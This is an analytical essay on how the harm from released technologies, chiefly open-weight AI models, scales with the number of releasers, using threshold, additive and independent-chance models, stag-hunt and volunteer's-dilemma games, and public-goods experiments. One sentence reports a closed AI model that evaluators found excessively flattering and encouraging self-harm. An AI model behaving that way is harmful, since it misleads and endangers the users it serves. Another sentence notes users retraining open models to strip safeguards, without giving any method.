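# One release or many: threshold and additive models of risk from released technologies

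## Release as a public bad: the basic ideas

Threshold and additive models describe how the danger from a technology depends on how many actors release it. In the threshold model, the full harm follows once a set number of actors release the technology. Unless stated otherwise, that number is one, so the first release gives everybody the technology and a second changes little. In the additive model, each release adds its own amount to total risk, regardless of the others. In the independent-chance model, which lies between the two, each release has a separate probability of leading to disaster. The choice of model matters most to an actor deciding whether to publish, because holding back may achieve a lot under one model and very little under another. Economists developed most of the tools for this problem decades ago to study dykes, epidemics and pollution, and the same tools apply to whether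 developers should publish their AI models.

### What it means to release a technology

Releasing a technology means making it freely copyable, so that nobody can recall it. The technology can be the design of a device, the genetic sequence of a virus, or the weights of an AI model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) defines weights as the numerical parameters that determine a model's behaviour and hold what it has learned. An open-weight release is one in which a developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. Restraint is an actor's decision not to release a technology it could release.

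AI companies use the word "release" more loosely, for any launch of a product. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes a spectrum of options, from access only through an API (an interface that passes users' requests to the developer's own computers) to public weights, with arrangements such as access for vetted researchers in between. Only making the weights public is release in the strict sense, because a developer who hosts a model keeps control of it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the powers this control includes: monitoring use, limiting the rate of requests, revoking access, updating safeguards, investigating abuse and shutting the model down. The developer has none of these powers over a downloaded copy. Its new holder can remove the safety mechanisms, retrain the model for another purpose, build it into an autonomous agent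 and pass the result on, all without the developer's knowledge.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that users have retrained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. It also compares a closed model with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. After the closed model launched, outside evaluators found that it was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI had no way to reverse the launch of gpt-oss-120b, which has over 3 million downloads a month.

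A developer can reverse a release by deleting the original download page only if nobody has yet saved a copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that motivated actors can still find a withdrawn model if others have stored or rehosted it, and that the developer cannot make users install a corrected version. Some techniques identify which base model a variant descends from, and others watermark weights so that copies remain identifiable. These techniques help people trace copies but not recall them, which is why *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) strongly emphasizes what developers do before they publish.

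### Public goods, public bads and how contributions add up

Economists call a good public when one person's use of it leaves as much for everyone else and nobody can be excluded from it, as with a stable climate. A public bad, such as dirty air, has the same two properties but does harm. A released technology can be both at once. Published model weights are a public good in this technical sense, because a million people can hold the same file and nobody can stop the next person from getting it. If the file also helps people do serious damage, the resulting danger is a public bad, and it falls on people who never downloaded the file.

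The amount of a public good or bad depends on what many actors do. An aggregation rule is the function that turns the contributions of n actors, x₁ to xₙ, into X, the total that everybody gets.

| Rule | Formula | Everyday case |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | Donations to a food bank |
| Maximum (best-shot) | X = max(x₁, …, xₙ) | A quiz team that always goes with its best-informed member |
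| Minimum (weakest-link) | X = min(x₁, …, xₙ) | A convoy, which sails at the speed of its slowest ship |
| k-of-n threshold | X = 1 if at least k of the n actors contribute, otherwise X = 0 | A committee that needs five of its nine members for a quorum |

When each actor's contribution is either yes or no, two of the other rules are special cases of the threshold rule. Setting k to 1 gives the maximum, and setting k to n gives the minimum.

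The aggregation rule depends on the facts of the case, not the general subject. Caparrós and Finus show this with species protection in *Coalition Formation to Provide Public Goods under Weakest-link Technology*. If a species needs its whole habitat and the habitat spans several countries, every country must protect its part, and the least protective one determines the outcome. If any one of several areas is enough for the species to survive, a single country can save it. So biodiversity has no single aggregation rule, and there is no reason to expect dangerous technology to have one either.

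Nor does a real case have to match one of these rules exactly. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, gives a formula for the cases between sum and minimum. Rank the contributions from smallest to largest, multiply each by a weight, and add:

X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

If every weight is one, the rule is the ordinary sum. If the first weight is one and the rest are zero, only the smallest contribution counts, which is the weakest-link rule. Weights that start at one and shrink give a rule between these two, in which the smallest contribution matters most but the others still matter a little. Weighted sums can also produce the other rules in the table. Placing the only nonzero weight on the largest contribution gives best-shot, and for yes-or-no contributions, placing it on the k-th largest gives a k-of-n threshold.

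### The island of Anarchia

The names "weakest-link" and "best-shot" come from a 1983 paper by the American economist Jack Hirshleifer. It opens with a story about Anarchia, a low, circular island with no government. Each landowner holds a stretch of the coast and decides alone how high a dyke to build there. When the sea rises, it comes in over the lowest dyke and floods everybody, so everyone's level of protection equals the height of that dyke.

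An owner on Anarchia who skimps floods along with the rest, so nobody can free-ride on a neighbour's effort. In the usual account of public goods, by contrast, everyone hopes that someone else will pay. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, reproduces a two-player version from a later textbook. Building costs an owner 1, and each owner gets a benefit worth 2 only if both build. Each comes out 1 ahead if both build and gets 0 if neither does. An owner who builds alone loses 1 and floods anyway.

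Each owner's best choice is to match the other, so there are two stable outcomes, one where both build and one where neither does. (There is a third, in which each tosses a fair coin.) With these payoffs, building is worthwhile only if the probability that the other owner will build is above one half. Larger groups need more trust. With four owners and the same costs and benefits, an owner must think it more likely than not that all three neighbours will build. If the neighbours decide independently, the owner must be about 79% confident that each one will build.

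Hirshleifer was hopeful that people would settle on the good outcome. *Flooding and the weak link game* (2012), a blog post that retells the story with four landowners, calls him too optimistic and reports that experimental subjects usually end up at the worse one. The post doesn't name the experiments, so it is hard to judge how often this happens, but the mechanism is clear, since a landowner who expects one neighbour to skimp would be wasting money on their own dyke.

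Brooks makes a different and good objection, which is that nothing in the story stops a worried owner from building a dyke around all of his own land, including the inland side. In Brooks's version, the island is a square split between two owners, so a full ring takes three lengths of dyke instead of two. It costs half as much again, but it works whatever the neighbour does. The weakest-link rule therefore holds only where people have no private protection, or none they can afford. Whether it holds for a released technology depends on the same condition. A bank can build something like a ring dyke by hardening its own computers against hacking tools that anyone may download, but it is much harder to think of an equivalent against an engineered virus.

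### The reversal of sign

The dykes are a good that people provide by acting. With dangerous technology, releasing it is the harmful act, and to provide the good everyone must refrain. Most of the confusion about release comes from this difference.

Let xᵢ be 1 if developer i releases and 0 if it abstains, and suppose that one release is enough for the full harm. The harm then follows the largest x, so release is best-shot. Now describe the same situation in terms of restraint. Let rᵢ = 1 − xᵢ, which is 1 for a developer who holds back. The good of keeping the technology out of circulation is

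1 − max(x₁, …, xₙ) = min(r₁, …, rₙ)

and this is weakest-link. Secrets work this way. One talkative person is enough to spread a secret, and for that very reason everybody who knows it has to keep quiet. Someone who calls open release a best-shot problem and someone who calls it a weakest-link problem may sound as if they disagree, when one is counting publications and the other is counting abstentions.

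If the harm needs k releases out of n possible ones, preventing it needs n − k + 1 actors to abstain. With five developers, all five must abstain if one release is enough to cause the harm, and three must abstain if it takes three releases. If the harm needs all five releases, as when five people each hold one piece of a torn map, a single abstention prevents it, so restraint becomes a best-shot problem. Only the sum keeps its name when we count abstentions instead of releases, because total abstentions equal five minus total releases and each actor counts for the same amount in both.

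Caparrós and Finus remark in a footnote that it makes no difference whether one speaks of providing a public good or reducing a public bad. This is true of incentives, since relabelling the choices doesn't change any payoff, but the names of the rules do not carry over. Someone who applies the label "best-shot" to restraint as well as release will wrongly conclude that one careful developer can protect everyone. *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2016) models a contest between a group of attackers that is as strong as its best member and a group of defenders that is as strong as its worst. When all the players value the prize equally, the outcome that also survives side deals among them has just one active attacker.

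Writers on AI policy have adopted the vocabulary of public goods, but not for release. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), a paper from research groups at Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and elsewhere, discusses three of the rules in part of one page. It classifies shared standards for assessing safety as "aggregate efforts". It classifies basic monitoring in every country that builds or uses AI as "weakest link", because unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone. Its example of "single best-shot" is a breakthrough in safety research that others could then adopt.

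These are all ways people supply safety. Blomquist and colleagues give no formulas or k-of-n rule, don't note that a best-shot harm makes for a weakest-link good, and don't discuss the release of model weights. Their remark about unsafe development anywhere is in effect the threshold model described in terms of restraint, but they don't develop it, and this weakens their argument. They describe rivalry between states over safety as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. If safety is weakest-link, the game may be more like Anarchia, where an actor who trusts the others wants to do its part. Which game applies depends on how much an actor gains by defecting. A developer who earns more from publishing than it loses from the resulting harm is still in a prisoner's dilemma.

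### The effect of one actor's restraint

To compare the models one needs a single measure of what holding back achieves:

effect of restraint = (total expected harm if the actor releases) − (total expected harm if the actor abstains)

"Expected" means averaged over everything that might happen, with each possibility weighted by its probability. A positive number means that restraint reduces harm.

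A release can contribute to an attack without adding to total harm. Suppose criminals use a developer's published model in an attack, but would otherwise have carried out the same attack just as easily with a rival's model. People may reasonably blame the developer, but in that instance the release added nothing to total harm. An actor is pivotal when its choice decides whether the harm occurs, given what all the others do, so the developer was not pivotal in this case.

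Release also has benefits, which the measure leaves out. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* lists several, including private use on one's own machines, adaptation to neglected languages, reproducible research and independent auditing. A developer would have to weigh these against the effect of restraint, so a small positive effect is not by itself a reason to hold back.

A simplified example lets us compare the two models of risk. Five developers hold equally dangerous models. One is deciding whether to release, and each of the other four will release with probability q, independently of what any other developer does. The greatest possible harm is 100 units, which could be lives or billions of dollars, for example. In the threshold version, the first release causes all 100 units of harm and later releases add none. In the additive version, each release causes 20 units.

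| Developers who release | Total harm, threshold version | Total harm, additive version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 100 | 20 |
| 2 | 100 | 40 |
| 3 | 100 | 60 |
| 4 | 100 | 80 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 |

The versions agree only at the top and bottom of the table, so any difference in what restraint achieves comes from how harm depends on the number of releases, not from its total size. The set-up is artificial because real models are not equally dangerous and the timing of a release also matters. The boldest assumption is probably that developers decide independently, since they watch one another and one release may well prompt the next. Under that assumption, though, the deciding developer needs to know only q and which column of the table applies.

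## When one release is enough

In the threshold version of the five-developer example, restraint prevents harm only if the other four hold back too. Each of them abstains with probability 1 − q, so all four do so with probability (1 − q)⁴. If the deciding developer releases, the harm is 100 units for certain. If it abstains, the expected harm is 100 units times the chance that at least one of the four releases, which is 1 − (1 − q)⁴. Subtracting gives

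effect of restraint = 100 − 100[1 − (1 − q)⁴] = 100(1 − q)⁴

When q is 0.2, the developer's restraint cuts expected harm by 41 units, from 100 to 59. That is a lot for one actor, though more than half the danger remains. When q is 0.9, restraint cuts expected harm by 0.01 units. If each release added 20 units, restraint would cut expected harm by 20 units in both cases.

The effect of restraint shrinks quickly as q rises because the probabilities multiply. At q = 0.5, only 6 units are left. Adding rivals reduces the effect in much the same way. With nine others instead of four, and q back at 0.2, it is 13 units.

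When some rivals are more likely to release than others, using their average probability in the formula overstates the effect of restraint. Suppose three of the four each release with probability 0.05 and the fourth with probability 0.9. The average is about 0.26, which gives an effect of 30 units. Multiplying the four separate probabilities of abstaining gives 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.1, or about 0.09, so the actual effect is 9 units. The rival most likely to release matters far more than the typical one, and if any rival is certain to release, restraint has no effect, however careful the others are.

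### The release game

The calculation so far takes q as given, but q depends partly on what developers expect of one another, because each rival faces the same decision and has its own guess about what the others will do.

A simple game captures this. Each developer gains g if it releases, perhaps in users or reputation. Every developer loses D if anyone releases, whether or not it released anything itself. These are the payoffs to one developer when g is 5 and D is 10:

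| This developer | Nobody else releases | Somebody else releases |
|---|---|---|
| Releases | 5 − 10 = −5 | 5 − 10 = −5 |
| Holds back | 0 | −10 |

A developer does better by 5 if it holds back when nobody else releases. If somebody else releases, the damage happens anyway, so the developer does better by 5 if it releases too. The game therefore has two equilibria, meaning outcomes in which no developer can do better by changing only its own choice. In one, nobody releases and each developer gets 0. In the other, everybody releases and each gets −5, which is worse for all five. An outcome in which only some developers release can't last, because the others can no longer prevent the damage and would gain by releasing.

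The same reasoning works for any positive g smaller than D. The game has the same structure as Anarchia, with abstaining in place of building. Game theorists call it a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but can each leave and catch a hare alone.

If g is larger than D, each developer does better by releasing, whatever the others do. In this simple version, each developer ends up with a net gain of g − D, and only outsiders are worse off. The developers face a prisoner's dilemma among themselves only if their releases also compete for the same users. Suppose a lone releaser gains 12, but each gains only 5 when all five release. Each still does better by releasing, and together they end up at −5.

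D covers only what the developer loses. Harm to the public affects the developer's decision only if the developer cares about the public or a court might make it pay. g can therefore exceed D even when the harm to everyone else is many times larger than both.

### The tipping point

There is one more equilibrium when g is below D, in which every developer releases with the same probability q. A developer will leave its choice to chance like this only if releasing and holding back are equally good. Releasing brings g for certain, and it costs D only if nobody else would have released. The two balance when

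D(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹ = g, or (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹ = g/D

With five developers and g/D = 0.5, q is about 0.16.

This equilibrium is unstable. Suppose the developers believe that each rival will release with probability 0.2 instead of 0.16. With D at 10, the expected loss from releasing is 4.1, which is less than the gain of 5, so everyone prefers to release. As they notice this about one another, q climbs until all of them release. If they instead believe q is 0.1, the expected loss is 6.6, everyone prefers to hold back, and q falls to zero. So 0.16 is better understood as a tipping point than as a forecast of what developers will do.

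*Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games* (Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke, 2013) proves that this happens in groups of any size. In its model, players from a large population meet in random groups, and a strategy spreads when it has a higher payoff than the alternative. If a good is produced only when everyone in the group cooperates, a player loses by cooperating unless all the others cooperate too. So if the good is worth more to a cooperator than what they give up to produce it, the gain from cooperating changes sign exactly once, from negative to positive, as the number of other cooperators rises. That single change is enough to make universal cooperation and universal non-cooperation both stable, and the point between them unstable.

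The tipping point depends heavily on how many developers there are and how tempting it is to release. Restraint survives only while developers put the chance that any given rival will release below these figures:

| Number of developers | g/D = 0.1 | g/D = 0.5 | g/D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| 5 | 44% | 16% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 11% | 3.6% | 0.6% |

If there are twenty developers and the gain from releasing is half the loss, each developer will release if it thinks each rival has even a 4% chance of doing so. A developer that has four rivals and gives each an even chance of releasing should hold back only if the loss D is more than 16 times the gain g. All the developers are better off if nobody releases, but in a large group they need a great deal of trust in each other to sustain that outcome.

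### The volunteer's dilemma

A better-known game is easy to confuse with this one. In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) analyses a group in which one volunteer can provide a good for everybody but has to bear the burden alone. For example, when several people witness an accident, one call for an ambulance is enough, but each would rather somebody else rang. If they all wait, no ambulance comes. Diekmann links this to "diffusion of responsibility", which the psychologists Darley and Latané described in 1968.

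In both games a single act settles the outcome for the whole group, but a volunteer makes a sacrifice to help the others, while a releaser gains by harming them. A witness wants to call only if no other witness does, since a second call is wasted and no call at all is a disaster, whereas a developer in the release game wants to do the same as its rivals.

The mathematics is almost identical. If the good is worth 1 to each of n people, volunteering costs c, and each person volunteers with probability p, they are indifferent when (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = c. With five people and a cost of 0.5, p is about 0.16, as before, but here that point is stable. If people volunteer more often, each can rely more on the others and has less reason to volunteer. If they volunteer less often, volunteering becomes worthwhile again. The proof by Peña and colleagues also covers this case. The gain from volunteering changes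 from positive to negative as the number of other volunteers rises, which makes the mixed equilibrium stable and both extremes unstable.

The mixed equilibrium is not a very good outcome, however. With five witnesses, the chance that anybody rings is 58%, against 75% with two. *Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict* gives this as the reason the benefit to a group falls as the group grows. Diekmann points out that players in the mixed equilibrium expect no more than they could get by volunteering. He considers "superrationality", roughly the idea that people who reason alike should choose the rule that would serve them best if they all followed it. But that rule isn't an equilibrium, since each person would do better by departing from it. He finds a definite answer only for the version in which the players can talk freely first.

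Sharing a safety technique is closer to the volunteer's dilemma than publishing dangerous weights is. Each laboratory may be tempted to wait for another to do the research, so the worry is that nobody will do it, whereas the worry with dangerous weights is that somebody will publish them.

### When harm takes several releases

Some technologies are dangerous only in combination. A model that can plan an attack may be of little use until someone also publishes the tool that carries it out. To cover such cases, the game has to allow for harm that requires releases by more than one player but not by all of them.

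Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984) give the general form in *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*. Each player decides whether to make a fixed contribution, and the group gets the good only if enough players contribute. Nöldeke and Peña (2020) study the version without refunds in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game* and note that it becomes the volunteer's dilemma when one contributor is enough. It becomes an assurance problem, like the release game, when everyone has to contribute.

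Now count releases instead of contributions, and suppose the full harm follows when k of the n developers release. A developer is pivotal if exactly k − 1 of the others release, because its own release is then the one that completes the set. If the others decide independently, each releasing with probability q, the chance of this is

P(pivotal) = C(n − 1, k − 1) × qᵏ⁻¹ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n − 1, k − 1) is the number of ways to pick k − 1 developers from n − 1. Multiplying by the harm gives the effect of restraint. When k is 1, this is the earlier result, (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹. With five developers, a harm that takes two releases, and q = 0.25, the chance is 0.42, so restraint is worth 42 units.

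When two releases are needed, no other value of q gives a higher figure. Nöldeke and Peña show that the chance of being pivotal peaks when q equals (k − 1)/(n − 1), which is a quarter here. The chance is low if rivals hardly ever release, because a second release will probably never come and one alone does no damage. It is also low if they nearly always release, because two of them will probably do so anyway. When all five pieces are necessary, restraint becomes more valuable the more likely the others are to release, so a developer can't excuse its own release by pointing out that its rivals will probably publish. At q = 0.9, restraint is worth 66 units in that case, against 0.01 when a single release is enough.

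The incentives suggest that developers will not find restraint easier when the harm takes two releases. With k = 2, it is no longer an equilibrium for nobody to release, because any one developer can publish, collect g and do no harm. An arrangement in which one developer publishes and the other four hold back can last, though it is unequal. This is an instance of Palfrey and Rosenthal's general result that it is an equilibrium for exactly the efficient number of players to contribute. Here the contribution is restraint and the efficient number is four, but the game does not determine which developer publishes.

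If the developers can't settle that, and all of them use the same probability q, they may do worse than when one release was enough. With g at 5 and D at 10, a developer's expected loss from releasing is at most 0.42 × 10 = 4.2, which is less than its gain of 5, so the only equilibrium in which they all behave alike is for everyone to release. Nöldeke and Peña prove more generally that above a certain cost of contributing, nobody contributes in a symmetric equilibrium. They also show that if the number of contributors required is fixed and greater than one, the best symmetric equilibrium gets worse as the group grows. Adding developers hurts restraint even more, because each new developer raises the number who must hold back.

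The binomial formula assumes that the releases are interchangeable, so it doesn't apply when someone needs both a model and a tool. Suppose two developers hold a suitable model, three others hold the missing tool, and each of them releases with probability 0.2. A developer with the model is pivotal if the other model stays private and at least one tool is released, which has a probability of 0.8 × (1 − 0.8³), or 0.39. For a developer with the tool, the probability is 0.8² × (1 − 0.8²), or 0.23, so withholding the scarcer piece, here the model, is more likely to make a difference.

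Palfrey and Rosenthal also compare rules with and without refunds. For every mixed equilibrium without a refund, they find a corresponding one with a refund in which players expect more contributors. If a developer can still publish after a rival does, it has a partial refund, because it hasn't given up g permanently. That makes holding back less risky than it is under the payoffs above.

### What happens in the laboratory

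The theory shows that nobody releasing and everybody releasing are both stable outcomes, but not which one people will reach. Public goods experiments give some idea if we treat restraint as the contribution, though none of them involved publishing a technology.

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, compared the sum, weakest-link and best-shot rules. Theory predicts the least free-riding under weakest-link and the most under best-shot. When the subjects moved in turn, their behaviour strongly confirmed this under all three rules. When they made sealed bids instead, their behaviour only partly approached the theoretical ideal. Taking turns makes it easy to coordinate under weakest-link because the second player has an incentive to match the first, and the first can count on it.

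Developers can also watch one another, but they can't really take turns at restraint. A developer that held back yesterday can publish today, so rivals never see a final decision to hold back. Harrison and Hirshleifer also studied the rules with only two players, according to Croson, Fatas and colleagues (2015) in *Excludability*. Two is the smallest possible group and the easiest case in the table of tipping points.

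Croson and colleagues studied teams of four, drawn from 272 economics undergraduates in Valencia. Students kept part of their money and put the rest into a team project, and each received twice the team's average, minimum or maximum contribution, depending on the rule. Some teams played ten rounds, and then a surprise ten more, under a sanction that denied the lowest contributor any share of the proceeds. Under the average and maximum rules, the sanction raised contributions to almost everything the students had. Under the minimum rule, it had much less effect unless the team also divided the excluded member's share among the others. This was because members who had contributed a lot still received a payoff based on the lowest contribution, and some of them quickly cut back. Similarly, penalizing a developer that has already published may deter the next release, but it doesn't compensate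 those who held off.

The most informative experiment for the release problem is reported in *One bad apple spoils the barrel* (2024). It used larger groups and tested what happens when people don't know how much restraint is enough. The subjects were 580 university students in Vienna, in groups of ten. Each student had 20 tokens, and everyone in a group lost €15 if the group missed its target. Under the weakest-link rule, every member had to reach the target individually, while under the summation rule only the group's total counted. Some groups knew the target, which was 15 tokens each or 150 in total. The others knew only that it was between 10 and 20 each, or between 100 and 200 in total, with every whole number equally likely.

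Each student played twice. In the first round nobody could communicate, and nobody learned the result. The experimenters then reshuffled the groups and let each student propose a group total and pledge a personal contribution. Neither was binding. These were the average chances of reaching the target:

| Rule and target | Without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link, target known | 30% | 90% |
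| Weakest-link, target uncertain | 2% | 15% |
| Summation, target known | 30% | 60% |
| Summation, target uncertain | 37% | 50% |

Even slight uncertainty about the target, which could be 14, 15 or 16 tokens, cut the weakest-link groups' chance of success with pledges to 46%, about half the figure for a known target. The summation groups' chance did not drop significantly under either degree of uncertainty.

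Average contributions hardly differed between known and uncertain targets, so the weakest-link groups failed because of a few individuals, not because students became less generous overall. With the target uncertain, 5% of the students contributed nothing. At that rate, about 40% of randomly formed groups of ten will contain at least one such student, and in fact 40% of the groups had no chance of success because somebody had contributed less than the lowest possible target. Generous members can make up for such a shortfall under summation but not under weakest-link.

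For developers, the equivalent of an unknown target is doubt about which models are dangerous. If everyone knows which kind of model would do the damage if published, each developer knows what not to release. But if the danger could begin anywhere within a range of abilities, each developer has to decide how capable a model to release, and the most capable one released determines the outcome for everyone.

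The results with pledges are encouraging. When the target was known, 77% of the students contributed exactly what they had pledged under weakest-link, against 52% under summation. This fits the theory, because a player in a weakest-link group who expects the others to keep their pledges gains nothing by breaking their own. The round with pledges always came second, so practice could explain some of the improvement, although the students had no feedback to learn from.

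Earlier experiments by Barrett and Dannenberg, on which the Vienna design builds, give less reason to rely on promises. Under summation with an uncertain target, their subjects pledged almost as much as the Vienna students but contributed only about half of what they pledged. The chance of success fell from 80% with a known target to 7% with an uncertain one. The subjects had played five practice rounds first and may have learned from them how other people behave. It isn't clear which result would hold for people who already know one another's record, as AI developers do.

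### From students to developers

Student experiments are good at isolating causes, because when only the rule changes and the people, money and instructions stay the same, the difference in results is probably due to the rule. They provide decent evidence that uncertainty is worse for a weakest-link group than for one that adds up contributions, and that talking helps.

The percentages themselves don't carry over. In *Public Goods*, a survey of the experimental literature, Ledyard (1993) counts at least twelve design choices behind even the simplest experiment, from the number of subjects to whether they may talk. For each choice, at least one experimenter had found a significant effect on contributions. Predicting which equilibrium a group will reach is also hard. In a stag hunt, Spiller and Bolle clearly reject the theory that people make the safest choice when they can't tell what others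 will do. They find moderate support for the theory that people aim for the outcome best for everyone, but the Vienna students failed to reach that outcome whenever the target was uncertain. They also conclude that no theory in which all players are alike can describe how people behave.

That last point matters more for developers than the size of the stakes. The Vienna students all had the same tokens and the same €15 to lose, and the study left unequal players to later research. AI developers differ in what they would gain from publishing and in how much of the harm would reach them. A student who contributed nothing was making a mistake or gambling, but a developer whose g is larger than its D does better by publishing even if it fully trusts all its rivals, so their pledges give it no reason to hold back.

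## When each release adds to the risk

If developer i's release adds aᵢ units of harm, and xᵢ is again 1 if it releases and 0 if it abstains, the additive model gives

total harm = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ

Developer i's choice affects only one of these terms. If the developer abstains, that term becomes zero and the rest stay the same, so abstaining lowers the total by aᵢ. In the five-developer example, this reduction is 20 units at any q, even if all four rivals have already published.

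In the threshold model, restraint is worth 100(1 − q)⁴ units, which equals the additive model's 20 units when q is about 0.33. The greatest possible harm is the same in both models, but restraint is worth more in the threshold model if each rival is less than 33% likely to release, and less if each is more likely than that. With n developers, restraint is worth the same in both models when (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹ = 1/n, which gives a q of 50% for two developers and about 15% for twenty.

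A developer with no idea what q is might treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The average of 100(1 − q)⁴ over those values is exactly 20, so on average restraint is worth the same in both models. In the additive model the developer can count on the 20 units whatever its rivals do, but in the threshold model 87% of the average comes from values of q below the crossover, so the developer is betting that its rivals are cautious.

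The models also give different estimates of how much an incomplete agreement helps. Suppose three of the five developers agree to hold back, and the other two each release with probability 0.5. In the additive model, the agreement cuts expected harm by 60 units, whatever the other two do. In the threshold model, it cuts expected harm by 25 units, because it prevents harm only if the other two also hold back.

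### The additive game

Suppose a developer gains g by releasing, and each release costs every developer d, including the one that releases. With g at 5 and d at 2, five releases cost each developer 10, the same total loss as in the release game. These are the payoffs to one developer:

| This developer | No others release | Two others release | All four others release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases | 5 − 2 = 3 | 5 − 6 = −1 | 5 − 10 = −5 |
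| Holds back | 0 | −4 | −8 |

Releasing is better by 3 in every column, because the developer gains 5 and bears only 2 of the harm it causes. So all five release and each gets −5, though each would have got 0 if none had released. The same happens for any g between d and nd. If g is below d, nobody wants to release. If g is above nd, the developers come out ahead even when they all release, though outsiders may not.

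This is a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Dawes (1980), in *Social Dilemmas*, a review of psychological research on such games, describes one with poker chips. Each of three players holds up a blue or red chip. A blue chip earns its holder $1. A red chip earns its holder $3 but costs all three players $1 each. A player therefore gains $1 by switching from blue to red, but if all three switch, each earns nothing instead of $1. Dawes compares holding up a red chip to deciding to pollute.

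Someone who cooperates alone can do very badly. In *The Social Dilemma Game*, five players start with $15 each and choose between earning $25 with no side effects and earning $50 but costing every player $10. A player who takes the $25 while the other four take the $50 loses the whole starting $15.

Universal restraint and universal release have the same payoffs here as in the release game. In the release game, a lone releaser suffers the full loss of 10, so universal restraint is also an equilibrium. In the additive game, a lone releaser loses only 2 and does better by releasing even if it is certain that nobody else will. Trust is therefore not enough to sustain restraint, and universal release is the only equilibrium.

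In the additive game, a penalty of more than 3 for each release would make restraint the better choice, whatever a developer expected of its rivals. In the threshold game, developers who expect others to release would need a penalty of more than 5 to hold back, but developers who already trust one another need none. Dawes warns that rewards and policing can cost more than cooperation is worth. Joint restraint is worth 5 to each developer here, so the five would lose money by spending more than 25 on enforcement. A government that also counted harm to the public might reasonably spend more.

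People in experiments cooperate more than one would expect from these payoffs. Dawes describes a 1977 experiment in which groups of eight played once for real money. Defecting paid $8 more than cooperating, whatever the others did, but everyone got $2.50 if all cooperated and nothing if all defected. In groups that could not communicate, 31% cooperated, compared with 72% in groups that could. Some subjects wanted to leave by the back door to avoid the people who had double-crossed them. Talking did not change the payoffs, so it probably worked by making people understand the dilemma, trust one another and feel bad about cheating. A company's board would probably feel this guilt less strongly than someone who has to walk out past the people they cheated.

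Dawes also cautions against relying on the many experiments in which the same two people repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma. With two players, each can punish a defection by defecting next time, and all the harm falls on the offender. If one of five developers publishes a model to punish a rival, it also harms the three that held back.

### Separate chances of disaster

Simple addition breaks down for a disaster that can happen only once. If each of five releases had a 30% chance of causing it, the sum would be 150%. The independent-chance model avoids this problem. Let r be the chance that any one release leads to disaster, independently of the others. After m releases, people escape only if none of the m leads to disaster, so

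P(disaster) = 1 − (1 − r)ᵐ

| r | One release | Two releases | Five releases | Added by the fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 2% | 4.9% | 0.96 points |
| 0.1 | 10% | 19% | 41% | 6.6 points |
| 0.5 | 50% | 75% | 96.9% | 3.1 points |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

At r = 0.01 the model is almost additive, and at r = 1 it is the threshold model. For values of r in between, later releases add less risk than earlier ones because the disaster may well have happened without them.

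Suppose a disaster would do 100 units of harm, each release independently causes it with probability r, and each of four rivals releases with probability q. A developer that holds back then reduces expected harm by 100r(1 − rq)⁴ units. At r = 0.5, this reduction falls from 33 units to 5 as q rises from 0.2 to 0.9. At r = 0.01, it falls only from 0.99 to 0.96.

Whether risks simply add up depends on the number of releases as well as on r. A hundred releases at r = 0.01 give a 63% chance of disaster, and the hundredth adds less than 0.4 percentage points. For example, Klotz (2015) estimates from US Centers for Disease Control data that each laboratory has a 0.2% chance per year of an infected worker carrying a dangerous pathogen out. His totals, which match a period of ten years, are about 2% for one laboratory and 45% for thirty, whereas simple addition would give 59% for thirty. If the yearly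 rate is ten times lower, thirty laboratories have a 5.8% chance of at least one escape, and addition gives almost the same answer.

Klotz also gives a far lower estimate of the yearly rate, one in a million, from an analysis by the virologist Ron Fouchier. With that figure, the total for thirty laboratories is 0.03%. This disagreement about r affects the total far more than the choice between adding the risks and using the exact formula.

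The formula suits a harm that can happen only once, or one so bad that a repeat would hardly matter. For harms that recur, such as fraud, it makes more sense to count incidents. Five releases that each have a 50% chance of causing their own incident will cause 2.5 incidents on average, with each release adding half an incident regardless of the others. So a high r is compatible with the additive model if every incident does separate damage.

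A release also creates many chances of disaster because many people use it. *if a little is good is more better*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this point against the argument that publishing a model is fine because textbooks already teach the same things. In its hypothetical example, 0.01% of people would cause a global pandemic if they learned enough biology. The chance of a pandemic would then be about 10% if a thousand people learned enough, and over 99.9% if 100,000 did.

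In the comments, the post's author gives an example that includes benefits. Each use of a technology has a 99% chance of doing 2 units of good and a 1% chance of a disaster that does 100 units of harm and wipes out all the gains. One use is worth 0.98 units on average, but a thousand uses are worth about −100. The expected total is highest at around 50 uses and turns negative at 125. The percentages are invented, but the example shows why a small group's safe experience with a technology is weak evidence of what happens when everybody has it.

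The developers' incentives also depend on r. If a developer would lose L in the disaster, being the first of five to release adds rL to its expected loss, and being the fifth adds only r(1 − r)⁴L. When g lies between these two amounts, nobody releasing and everybody releasing are both equilibria, as in the threshold game. With r = 0.5 and L = 10, the amounts are 5 and 0.3, so trust matters for a wide range of gains. With r = 0.01 and L = 1,000, they are 10 and 9.6, so for almost any g the developer's best choice is the same whatever its rivals do.

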